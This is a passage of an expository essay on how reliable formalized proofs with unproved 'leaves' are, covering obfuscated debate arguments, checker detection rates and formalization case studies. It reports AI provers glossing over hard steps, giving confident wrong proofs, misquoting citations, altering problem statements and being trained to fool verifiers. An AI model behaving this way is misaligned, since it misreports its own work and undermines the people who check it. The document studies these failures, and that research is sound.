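The low end assumes that no two leaves fail together, so their chances of failure add up. This is the same worst case that makes a proof as unstable as possible in the debate theory. The high end assumes that failures coincide as much as they can, and even then the whole set is no more reliable than its weakest leaf. With these inputs, formalizing the three sketched leaves helps much more than formalizing all nine cited ones.

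The leaves that remain late in a project may also be more likely than average to be false. Suppose formalizers attempt every node and prove 85% of the true ones. They can't prove any of the false ones, so if 1% of all nodes were false at the outset, about 6% of the unproved nodes are false. This reasoning applies to a lemma that became an assumption after several failed attempts, but not to a leaf that the project cited from the start and never tried to prove.

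Spot checks help less than one might hope. A referee who picks four of the twelve leaves at random, and recognizes a false leaf 70% of the time, catches a single false leaf with probability

$$\tfrac{4}{12} \times 0.7 \approx 0.23.$$

The probability of catching a lone false leaf rises to 0.57 if the referee reads all three sketched leaves and one cited leaf, because the false leaf is probably a sketched one. If the referee then finds nothing wrong, the probability that all twelve leaves are true rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

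Repeating the checks would also help if they were independent. Three readings of a false leaf, each with a detection rate of 0.7, would catch it 97% of the time. But checkers tend to miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports on a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve separate rounds of checking by three AI systems found no error in the draft. OSVerify, a checking tool from Liu's own group, then found one that affected three places. If each round had independently had even a 20% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only 7% of the time. This is a single case that the tool's developers chose to report, but it is a reason not to multiply miss rates together.

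### Where an author puts the weak step

So far we have assumed that the false leaf's position is random. But an author under pressure to succeed tends to put the weak step where checking is poorest, in which case the average detection rate no longer matters.

Suppose that referees catch a false cited leaf 90% of the time, because they can look it up, but catch a false sketched leaf only 10% of the time. The average over the twelve leaves is still 70%. An author who knows these rates and needs one false statement will put it in a sketched leaf. A referee who reads everything catches it 10% of the time, and one who reads four leaves at random catches it 3% of the time. If a referee can read only four leaves, the best strategy is to read all three sketched leaves and one cited leaf chosen at random, which gives a 10% chance of detection wherever the false leaf is. No other strategy does better,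 because the referee already reads every sketched leaf. Raising the chance above 10% requires making the sketched leaves easier to check, for example by splitting them up or formalizing them.

The draw has to be random. If the referee always reads the same cited leaf, the author can safely put a false statement in any of the other eight.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. While building a multi-agent prover, An, Ye and colleagues (*QED*, 2026) observed that AI coding agents working on research-level proofs often recognized the hard step and then got past it with phrases like "clearly, X holds", while writing out routine steps in excessive detail. A referee who samples lines from such a proof will mostly read correct routine mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proof problems, found that models almost never declined to answer and tended to give a convincing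 wrong proof rather than admit that they were stuck. Those models are now old, but any system that gets credit only for finished proofs has the same incentive.

Retrying has a similar effect. If an author keeps rewriting a false leaf until it passes, and each version independently has a 0.7 chance of being caught, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 83%. A strict enough checker can prevent this. QED's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs in one configuration, and the experts who had posed the problems agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but 17 correct acceptances are also compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to about 16%.

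A weak checker does more damage when many agents build on one another's lemmas. Liu compares the buildup of false lemmas in the shared graph to a denial-of-service attack. In one run, Pharos, a system from Liu's group, collected 273 lemmas that an AI verifier had accepted and used four of them in its final proof. If 1% of the lemmas were false and the four were drawn at random, the proof would have about a 4% chance of containing a false one. The actual risk could be higher, because a proof search keeps whatever reaches the goal, and a false lemma can reach goals that true lemmas can't.

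### Choosing and misquoting published results

The 0.99 figure for cited leaves has the same problem. It might be right for a published theorem picked at random, but authors pick theorems because they finish a proof. If the headline theorem $T$ is false and the kernel has checked everything except the leaves, no set of true leaves can finish the proof, so an author who searches the literature will either find nothing that finishes it or find something false.

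Suppose that half the theorems an author attempts are true, and that the search finds citations that finish the proof for 20% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. The false ones get through because of a published mistake or a misreading. One finished proof in eleven then has a false conclusion, even if 99% of the literature is correct. An AI system can search much more persistently than a person can. A more persistent search might finish 30% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, and then a quarter of the finished proofs would have false conclusions.

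Published papers certainly contain mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker run on published AI papers. In a sample of 60 papers, experts confirmed 263 of the 316 problems it flagged, or more than four per paper. Many were slips that changed nothing important, and AI papers are probably less careful than mathematics papers, so the rate doesn't apply to mathematics. The result still suggests that a determined search through a large literature would find some mistakes.

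The author can also hide a false step by misquoting a true theorem, without needing a published mistake. An and colleagues found that agents built on strong models of early 2026 often misstated the theorems they cited, or cited papers that did not contain the claim. The agents also sometimes changed a quantifier or strengthened an assumption in the problem they were supposed to solve.

Checking that a reference exists does little about this. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now outdated model, wrote for three problems. All eight were wrong, yet an automatic citation checker confirmed 16 of their 22 citations. On two of the problems it flagged almost nothing, because the proofs cited real, well-known theorems.

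Even a faithful copy can be false, because papers leave some conditions unstated. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers. For seven of the papers, an AI audit found a missing assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem was false. One of these theorems bounds a threshold probability $p$ by a quantity that contains the factor $\log \ell$, where $\ell$ is a size parameter. The paper omits the condition $\ell \ge 2$. If $\ell = 1$, the logarithm is zero and the bound becomes $p \le 0$, although $p$ is always positive.

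### What follows from a false leaf

A human reader would supply the missing condition without noticing. In a proof assistant the omission is more serious, because a false statement that somebody can refute makes everything provable. Suppose that a project adopts the printed theorem as a leaf, and that someone wants to prove that every whole number is prime:

1. The leaf, with $\ell = 1$, gives $p \le 0$.
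2. It follows that "$p \le 0$, or every whole number is prime", since an "or" statement needs only one true half.
3. But $p > 0$, so the first half is false.
4. Therefore every whole number is prime.

The kernel accepts all four steps, which illustrate what logicians call the principle of explosion. No mathematician would use the leaf this way on purpose, but an automated search rewarded for closing goals may well find the contradiction, because it can be used to close every goal. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) notes in its guide to reading Lean code that an axiom is a global assumption. If the leaf is a Lean axiom, it can therefore also compromise proofs outside the part of the argument that needed it.

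Explosion is a practical danger only when somebody can refute the leaf. "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$" may be false, but deriving a contradiction from it would mean showing that such a factor exists, which nobody knows how to do. A proof that assumes this leaf can still reach a false conclusion without going through a contradiction.

Even with a false leaf, $T$ may be true, either because the proof uses the leaf only for $\ell \ge 2$ or for reasons unrelated to this proof. So 0.67 is a lower bound on the probability that $T$ is true. If four out of five theorems whose proofs contain a false leaf are still true, the probability for $T$ is about 0.93.

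The survival rate may well be that high for serious mathematics. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision in every case. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but less so for someone who wants to build on the proof or reuse one of its lemmas, since that lemma may be false.

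### Attacking the leaves

The simplest way to attack a leaf stated in Lean is to try to prove its negation, starting with extreme cases such as an empty set, $n = 0$ or $\ell = 1$. When this works, the kernel checks the refutation, so no human has to judge between the author and the critic.

Browning and colleagues used something close to this test. After reviewing all 50 statements by hand, they asked AI models to compare each one with its paper, to try proving or disproving special cases, and to look for an easy disproof of the whole statement. The audit found problems in 18 of the 50 cases, comprising the seven papers with missing assumptions and eleven others for which the team's own Lean statements contained mistakes.

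Trying to refute a leaf is a good way to catch a misquoted theorem, because a theorem quoted without one of its hypotheses often fails at the first extreme case anyone tries. It is nearly useless against a properly obfuscated leaf. The claim about the factors of RSA-2048 is easy to state in Lean, but stating it there makes it no easier to refute.

Another test is to try to derive a contradiction from all the leaves together, which can expose a clash between leaves that each look fine. Browning and colleagues mention the Fourier transform as a term whose meaning varies from paper to paper. Suppose that a project hasn't defined the transform in Lean and describes it only through three cited leaves:

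- The transform leaves the function $e^{-\pi x^2}$ unchanged.
- Stretching a function by a factor $c$ compresses its transform by $c$ and multiplies it by $c$.
- The transform leaves the function $e^{-x^2/2}$ unchanged.

The first and third leaves are correct in their own papers, which scale the transform differently. The function $e^{-x^2/2}$ is $e^{-\pi x^2}$ stretched by a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}$. The first two leaves therefore imply that its transform equals $\sqrt{2\pi}$ at zero, while the third implies that it equals 1. Together, the project's assumptions imply that $\sqrt{2\pi} = 1$, and any statement can be proved from them. A reviewer who compared each leaf with its source would have approved all three.

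The consistency test is especially useful when the author has written the leaves as hypotheses of $T$. If the hypotheses contradict one another, "if all twelve hold, then $T$" is a valid theorem that applies to nothing. The checklist in *CriticLean* (2025), which describes a method for training models to criticize formal statements, includes a related check for contradictions among the conditions, definitions and goal.

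Neither test can show that a leaf is true. A failed attack is evidence for a leaf only to the extent that the attack would have succeeded if the leaf were false. Barnes and Christiano place the same condition on a critic's failure to find a flaw. If an attack exposes half of all false sketched leaves, surviving it raises the probability that a leaf is true from 0.9 to only about 0.95.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

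Complexity theory has a way to make spot checks reliable, but only for formal proofs. An author can rewrite a formal proof in a redundant format, called a probabilistically checkable proof, so that a verifier who reads a few randomly chosen bits will reject any supposed proof of a false claim with substantial probability. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, showed how to convert any formal mathematical proof into a form that a verifier can check in far less time than it takes to read. The conversion encodes the run of a program that checks the proof, so the theorem must come with all its definitions, axioms and rules of inference. No such program exists for an informal leaf, which somebody accepted on judgment. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorem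 about probabilistically checkable proofs becomes false once a computation can consult a black box such as human judgment. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved a related impossibility for computations that query a random function. An author could still encode the implication from the twelve leaves to $T$, but the kernel has already checked that implication, and encoding it would not make the leaves more reliable.

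### Why cited leaves are a weaker case of the problem

The analogy with obfuscated arguments fits sketched leaves well, but it fits cited leaves much less well, and arguably not at all.

Barnes and Christiano's recipe depends on the dishonest debater being able to invent plausible subclaims that are coin flips if the answer is wrong. Someone writing a sketched leaf can do this. A cited leaf, however, has to be chosen from statements that other people published earlier for other purposes, and the literature is unlikely to contain a long chain of plausible coin flips that fit together. Catching a misquotation is also a much smaller task than searching a long argument for a flaw, because the critic only has to compare one Lean statement with one published statement and its surrounding conventions.

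Cited results have also been tested in ways that sketched leaves have not. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) gives a Bayesian argument that a mathematical claim deserves more confidence when several distinct lines of reasoning support it. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, studied networks of machine-aided proofs and reached a similar conclusion. Confidence along any single path of reasoning decays exponentially with its length, but the number of paths grows, and with enough of them belief can jump from uncertainty to near certainty despite a realistic rate of error. This is a fair objection to calculations like $0.99^{60}$, which give each node only one source of support. But the proof still needs all twelve leaves, and extra paths help only if they lead to the leaf itself, as they do when other mathematicians have reproved it or used it successfully.

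Later use can greatly reduce the chance that a cited theorem is false. Suppose a newly published theorem has a 5% chance of being false, and each later paper using it would have a 10% chance of exposing a mistake. After 20 such papers expose no mistake, the chance that the theorem is false falls to about 0.6%. After only one, it is still about 4.5%. The theorem would appear in the graph as a cited leaf in either case, so a project that accepts citations should probably check how much each cited result has been used.

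The best direct evidence for cited leaves comes from the same 50 *Annals* theorems. Browning and colleagues put the corrected statements on a public leaderboard in August 2026, and by 2 October the site had accepted Lean proofs of 40 of them. The other ten had been neither proved nor refuted. The main theorems of a leading journal therefore seem to be very reliable once their missing conditions are restored. But the sample is favourable, because the team began with the theorems that were easiest to state, and main theorems get far more scrutiny than technical lemmas late in a paper.

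Selection and misquotation both limit this defence. An author who looks for an obscure result that closes a gap tends to find one that few people have tested. Twenty successful papers are evidence for the theorem as published, with its hypotheses and conventions, but not for the author's Lean version if it omits one of those hypotheses.

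## Experiments: how often people and models find a false step

The calculations so far used made-up detection rates, such as a 70% chance that a referee recognizes a false leaf. Researchers have measured some actual rates, mostly in 2026 and mostly for AI models reading prose proofs. The models found about 90% of the wrong steps in competition proofs, but often only half to two thirds of the errors in research mathematics. There are hardly any figures for human experts, and none from the debate experiments that first drew attention to obfuscated arguments.

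### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and Christiano's team had researchers and paid contractors debate physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The first judges, hired through the recruitment service Positly, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one wrong on a quiz of easier physics problems. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't answer the debate question by themselves.

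The team drew the arguments as trees. Each node was a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the lower subquestions were supposed to imply the dishonest answer above them. A tree was flawed if some node didn't follow from the nodes below it, or if one of its dishonest answers was obviously worse than the honest one. The team found it could build an obfuscated tree for every physics question it had been studying. There seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to check every node, and at the early branches nobody could tell which half of the tree contained it.

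The honest trees were not much easier to defend. Two of them had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. In a tree with 25 leaves, a dishonest critic can use the tactic Bob used against Alice's correct proof by giving each leaf a 96% estimate.

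This shows that such arguments exist, but Barnes and Christiano give no win rates to show how often they succeed. The people who judged the trees indistinguishable were also on the team that built them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that the team had not tested this systematically. She added that an expert might well find an argument suspicious, but that this helps only if the expert can explain the suspicion to the judge. The tactic was less clearly useful in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater already had easier tricks.

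### AI proofs in front of expert referees

For mathematics, the closest thing to an expert test is First Proof, a series of challenges built on research problems with unpublished solutions. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in *First Proof* (2026) and briefly kept the answers encrypted. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but that the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had led it to believe the proof was wrong. It still gave at least five other proofs a high chance of being correct.

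Experts exposed a false proof within a week of its release, after its makers had missed the error. The experts had an advantage that readers of a new theorem lack, because the people who set the problem already knew the answer.

In the second, more formal round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and sent the 39 solutions to about 30 expert referees, two or three per solution. Seven problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. The most successful system, described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), met that standard on six. The referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine steps meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, a habit An and colleagues had noticed in coding agents.

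Citations were a particular weakness, even though the systems built by academic teams tried to check them. In 12 of the 39 solutions, referees flagged a reference that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. Some of these mistakes were harmless. One solution credited a smooth paper Möbius band to Michael Sadowsky, whose construction was not fully smooth. A 1977 paper by Halpern and Weaver does contain a smooth construction, so correcting the reference repaired the proof. Another solution attributed two key lemmas to papers that do not seem to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the lemmas, and all three recommended rejection.

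In a proof graph, both mistakes would have been cited leaves, the first a true statement with the wrong reference and the second a false statement. Checking the source would have shown a problem in both cases, but only the counterexample proved the second statement false.

First Proof gives no detection rate for the referees, because everyone else's verdicts are compared with theirs. Any error that all the referees missed therefore counts as correct mathematics. A solution can also pass without proving every lemma. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies that differ on this point. The policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error, while the policy for expert-level proofs treats it as a minor gap if the solution states the lemma and outlines a coherent route to it that nobody has found to fail. A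 sketched leaf fits that description quite well, so a proof that depends on one can be graded as correct under the second policy.

### How many errors a model finds

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, compared two methods of checking proofs with AI on three kinds of proof. In the simpler method, a model reads the whole proof and lists the errors. In the other, the model first rewrites the proof as a graph of short prose modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct. The rewritten proof is much like a blueprint in which every node is informal.

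The easiest test used 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, read each proof eight times, and a step counted as wrong if the model objected to it in any reading. Both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps.

The second test used 100 mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later corrected an error. In one paper, a reader had found a miscalculation that left the main results unchanged. In another, the proof of a lemma had failed, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. With the same model and eight readings, each method missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, though the modular method did slightly better than the simpler one.

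An error in a published proof matters to a project that cites the theorem only if it makes the theorem's statement false. Such errors aren't rare. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a collection of 717 known defects in papers, of which 224 were overclaims, meaning statements stronger than the paper supports. In one theorem, the error of a numerical method was supposed to shrink like $h^4$ as the step size $h$ goes to zero, but expanding the paper's own formula gives only $h^3$. A project that copied this theorem faithfully would have a false leaf.

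For the third test, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 solutions from the second round of First Proof. Referees had identified 24 errors in these solutions. The team switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and required it to explain what each error was as well as where it occurred. The model found 54% of the errors when it read whole proofs and 66% when it read them module by module. This supports the earlier suggestion that splitting a sketched leaf makes it easier to check, although the difference is only about three errors out of 24.

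Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, found higher rates on 21 AI-written proofs from the first round, of which experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. A checker got credit for an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. Sun's own method requires the model to expand every step in detail and state each outside theorem exactly, with a proof or a precise source. A step without this support stays open, and the proof passes only when every step is closed.

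| Checker | Proofs | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole proof | 16 from the second round | 54% of 24 errors | 24% of its objections |
| GPT-5.5, module by module | The same 16 | 66% of 24 errors | 23% of its objections |
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 21 from the first round | 77% of 10 invalid proofs | 24% of 11 valid proofs |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | The same 21 | 90% of 10 invalid proofs | 18% of 11 valid proofs |
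| Codex 5.4, Sun's method | The same 21 | 100% of 10 invalid proofs | 27% of 11 valid proofs |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because finding one fatal step is enough to reject an invalid proof, while Barkallah and colleagues counted every error separately. Sun's sample is also small, and ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. The models may also have seen the first-round proofs and the discussion of them, which were public. Sun discarded runs in which the model had visibly come across this material. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects it may have been trained on the answers.

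The proofs in Sun's study that are most relevant to informal leaves are those the simpler checkers wrongly accepted. These proofs were carefully structured but included false mathematical facts of a kind the model didn't know well. All three of the simpler checkers repeatedly accepted one such proof, from Google's research agent Aletheia. Sun's method detected the error, apparently because it requires support for outside results. A model that only checks whether each step follows from the previous ones is unlikely to detect a false citation, since the steps may still follow.

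*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also reports which errors GPT-5.5 and the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B missed. Faulty reasoning and missing pieces, which include unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments, were the main faults missed by both models and made up nearly 90% of the invalid proofs they accepted. The models missed misunderstandings of the whole problem less often. This pattern is a problem for sketched leaves, where an unjustified leap is the most likely fault.

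### Reading the proof again

Two independent readings that each find 54% of errors should together find 79%. On the First Proof solutions, Barkallah and colleagues found almost no improvement from repeated whole-proof readings. The modular method rose only from 66% to 71%, although two independent readings would have reached 88%. (Its readings all used the same rewritten proof, so they shared any mistake in the rewriting.)

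The likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 finds some errors nearly every time and others almost never, so 54% is an average over two very different groups. Repeated readings hardly help with the second group. They did help in the two easier tests, where more of the model's misses were apparently due to chance.

The source of the proofs may have made this worse. Three of the four systems in the second round ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Barkallah and colleagues excluded only one system, so at least two of the remaining three came from the same model family as the checker. Those systems had already tried to produce correct proofs, so an error that GPT-5.5 Pro could easily see had a good chance of being removed before submission. This left errors that this model family tends to overlook, although nobody chose them to evade the checker.

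In a proof graph, therefore, a clean report from the model that wrote a leaf is weak evidence that the leaf is correct, and ten clean reports are only slightly better. A review by a different model or a specialist is more likely to add information, although I know of no controlled measurement of how much.

### The price of false alarms

A checker can find every error by rejecting every proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the older model DeepSeek-V3 came close to this on one proof-checking task, where it claimed to find an error in all 247 correct proofs. The related model DeepSeek-Reasoner erred in the opposite direction and accepted 28 of 53 incorrect proofs. Gemini 3.1 accepted none of the incorrect proofs, while GPT-5.2 wrongly objected to 12% of the correct ones.

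In *AdvancedMathBench*, the stricter of the two models rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones, while the more lenient model rejected 17 and accepted 251. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that even small models can detect the vast majority of reasoning errors when given the right set of prompts, but some of those prompts led the models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

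Translating prose into Lean doesn't remove the problem. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks prose proofs this way. In a user study, the system rarely passed a proof that was wrong or incomplete, but it reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs, or 20%. If a checker made such mistakes independently at that rate, it would object to at least one of twelve true leaves 93% of the time. An objection somewhere in the graph would then be almost no evidence that the graph contains a false leaf. Each objection does, however, point to a specific place that a specialist can examine.

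Some false alarms were partly justified because they pointed to unstated assumptions. Sun's method rejected a valid proof because the proof assumed, without stating it, that a group was linear. Specialists in that field take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. In another case, the method flagged a division by the diagonal entries of a matrix because the stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero. The experts had assumed they were positive, as they are in typical applications.

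These objections are pedantic for a prose proof, but if somebody copied the same statements into Lean as leaves, the missing assumptions could make them false, as happened with the *Annals* theorem that omitted $\ell \ge 2$. A checker for leaves should probably be stricter than a checker for papers, and a project should expect to spend expert time reviewing the problems it flags.

A single score can also hide a correct objection. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), AI judges of university-level proofs would identify a fatal error and still award generous partial credit. One proof omitted a necessary assumption, that a graph was connected. Human graders took off half the marks, but the AI judges did not penalize the omission enough. Scores were more successful in *SnapJudge* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of flaws in proofs from withdrawn conference papers. A proof with a flaw that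 reviewers had found received a worse rating than a control proof 81% of the time. Such ratings are useful for deciding what to read first, but they are far from reliable enough to certify a leaf.

### When a prover tries every lemma

Formally stated lemmas allow a cleaner experiment, because a program can establish that a lemma is false without a referee. *Goedel-Architect* provides the best data. The AI model DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the graph of lemmas, and when a lemma looks false, the prover can try to prove its negation.

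The researchers ran this on the 672 problems of PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems in Lean. Over sixteen rounds of revision, the prover disproved at least one proposed lemma on 292 problems (43%), and never more than four on any problem. These counts are a lower bound on the number of false lemmas, because the prover also gave up on some that it judged false but couldn't disprove. They can't be converted into an error rate per lemma without the total number of lemmas proposed, but they show that a model that can solve most of these problems regularly writes false intermediate statements.

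Two of the false lemmas were very close to true ones:

- The first asserted that every non-decreasing function from the natural numbers to the integers with $f(mn) = f(m)f(n)$ has the form $f(n) = n^k$. The constant function $f(n) = 0$ is a counterexample. Adding the hypothesis $f(1) = 1$ repaired the lemma.
- The second asserted that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. This is how people write binary numbers, but Lean's library lists the last digit first, so the zero belongs at the beginning. The prover found the mistake at $n = 5$.

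A mathematician reading a prose version might have accepted both. The first omits a degenerate case that readers usually supply themselves, and the second is correct in ordinary notation. Both failed as soon as the prover tried a simple example, which supports the earlier advice to test every formal leaf at its extreme cases.

The first graphs led to complete proofs of 200 problems, and sixteen rounds of revision raised this to 508. Many revisions split a true lemma that was too hard to prove in one piece, so repairing false lemmas accounts for only part of the gain. On one problem, the prover ran out of budget on a lemma about a polynomial with five distinct integer roots. Its report proposed a separate lemma for each case, and the prover proved all of them in the next round. Starting from a prose proof and making up to four attempts raised the total to 597.

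In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) built a similar system around Gemini 3.1 Pro. It first proves a theorem from proposed lemmas, with `sorry` allowed only in the lemmas, which gives a theorem conditional on them. It then works on the lemmas in turn. The system solved 56.7% of a set of hard olympiad-style problems, compared with 40% for a version that could not share lemmas between branches of the proof. Kung and colleagues don't report how often the proposed lemmas were false, but they do document another way a leaf can be worthless.

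In that case the system was working on the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition without its usual AI reviewer, which judges whether proposed lemmas make the task easier. It unfolded the definitions in its goal to get a new lemma, then folded them back and proposed a further lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted each reduction because a statement implies itself. Without the reviewer the system failed in all eight attempts, while the full system solved the problem within two. Such a lemma may be true, but if a project accepted it as an informal leaf, the graph would appear to show progress even though the entire theorem was still unproved.

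False steps are relatively easy to find in competition problems, because the lemmas concern numbers, polynomials and finite sets. Lean's library covers these objects well, and small counterexamples are easy to test. A false lemma about an object that the library doesn't yet contain, or that nobody can compute, could go undetected much longer.

### Errors that nobody has located

The proof-checking benchmarks contain only errors that people have found, whether an author corrected them, a referee described them or an annotator labelled them. An obfuscated argument, by definition, contains an error that neither side can locate, so it could never enter such a benchmark. Detection rates on these benchmarks measure how well a model finds errors that people have already found, so they are likely to be too optimistic for the errors that remain in published or AI-written proofs.

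Starting from a conclusion known to be false avoids this problem, because any proof of it must contain an error, even if nobody knows where. The physics debates did this by having one debater always defend the wrong answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark whose creators ask AI models to prove false claims connected with recent papers. A second model classifies each response by whether it claims a proof, changes the statement, admits a limitation or rejects the claim. This second model agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 responses.

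That measures whether a proof's author admits failing, which matters a great deal for sketched leaves. It doesn't measure whether a critic could find the false step, because the judge already knows that the claim is false. The missing experiment would give the resulting proofs to critics who don't know this and count how often they name a step that really fails. It would also have to count separately the critics who only sense that something is wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* records that outcome separately, but only for proofs whose errors are already known.

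Training an author to deceive the critic would make the test harder still. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded one model for correct solutions that a weaker verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Later work has mostly focused on models that cooperate with the verifier. Barkallah and colleagues, for example, suggest training models to write proofs directly in modules that a verifier can check. The research-level tests described here all used errors that arose naturally, so they do not show how far detection rates would fall against an author who had learned the checker's weaknesses.

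## Case reports: false steps found when proofs were formalized

Formalizing an accepted proof in Lean can expose errors that nobody suspected, because it tests every step, including those that experts skim. In most of the reported cases, the false step was a slightly wrong version of a true statement, and the main theorem still held. The exception is a published theorem by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky that turned out to be false. For years, nobody could identify the faulty step.

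### A theorem misquoted by its own author

The best-documented case comes from Buzzard's Fermat project and concerns divided powers. Number theorists often need an expression like $x^n/n!$ in a ring where division by $n!$ is impossible. A divided power structure supplies a substitute, which is a family of functions $\gamma_n$ that obey the same rules as $x^n/n!$. One of these rules is

$$\gamma_m(x)\,\gamma_n(x) = \binom{m+n}{m}\,\gamma_{m+n}(x).$$

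In 1965 Norbert Roby published a construction that builds a universal algebra with divided powers, written $\Gamma_R(M)$, from any module $M$ over a ring $R$ (a module is like a vector space, but with scalars from a ring). Crystalline cohomology, one of the tools used in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, depends on this construction.

Antoine Chambert-Loir came across a mistake in Roby's proof while working on the translation into Lean. The proof needs to know what happens to the algebra when a ring $S$ built on $R$ takes the place of $R$. As Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain, Roby had already proved the correct formula in an earlier paper:

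$$S \otimes_R \Gamma_R(M) \;\cong\; \Gamma_S(S \otimes_R M).$$

In the proof of a lemma in the later paper, he quoted it as

$$S \otimes_R \Gamma_R(M) \;\cong\; \Gamma_S(M),$$

and used this false version to carry a divided power structure from one algebra to the other.

A small example refutes the misquoted formula. Let $R$ be the real numbers, and let $S$ and $M$ both be the complex numbers. Over the reals, $M$ has dimension two, so the left side is the ring of complex polynomials in two variables. Over the complex numbers, $M$ has dimension one, so the right side is the ring of complex polynomials in one variable. In the correct formula, both sides are polynomial rings in two variables. Anyone who had written the misquoted version as a formal leaf and tried to disprove it would probably have succeeded quickly.

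Roby's theorem was safe despite the error, because Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a sound argument for it in an appendix to their book on crystalline cohomology, and another proof was also in print. In a December 2024 blog post about the error, Buzzard reasoned that mathematicians had used crystalline cohomology so heavily since the 1970s that a real problem would have come to light. This is the earlier argument that later use tests a cited result. It held here for the theorem but not for the lemma, because most arithmetic geometers treat the construction as a black box and had no reason to examine the false formula in its proof.

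The repair follows the same broad idea as Roby's proof and the Berthelot–Ogus sketch:

1. Begin with a field that contains the rational numbers. Division by $n!$ is possible there, so the divided powers exist.
2. Inside that field, take a ring of polynomials with integer coefficients. Show that the algebra of a free module over this ring (one with a basis) sits inside the algebra over the field, and that the divided powers do not lead out of it.
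3. Map this algebra onto the one for the original ring and module, and check that the divided powers survive the passage to the quotient.

The Lean file for this argument has about 900 lines. Berthelot and Ogus's appendix summarizes in 15 pages material that takes over 100 pages in full. The project needed around 10,500 new lines of code, in addition to about 8,000 for the basic theory in *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025).

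The second step relies on an explicit basis for the algebra of a free module. Roby had proved that this basis exists, but the Lean proof was unfinished in December 2025, so the project assumed the result as an axiom. The repaired theorem therefore still depended on one result not proved in Lean, cited from the earlier paper in which Roby had stated the isomorphism correctly.

In the abstract of his talk *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) listed "some old mathematics which we've poked holes in" among the project's unexpected consequences. He did not think the holes threatened Fermat's Last Theorem. In the slides for another talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) wrote that everything seemed fine so far, and that he had seen nothing particularly worrying while lecturing on the reduction to results from the 1980s.

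### A false claim in an AI-written exposition

In July 2026 the same project produced the closest real example of a plausible false node in a formalization plan. Buzzard was running a workshop in London from 6 to 10 July to advance the Fermat project, and the technology company Logos was bringing a tool that turns prose mathematics into Lean. He needed a Lean development of finite flat group schemes. These are finite groups described by polynomial equations, which allows them to be studied over many number systems at once. The "flat" condition ensures that their size does not change from one system to another.

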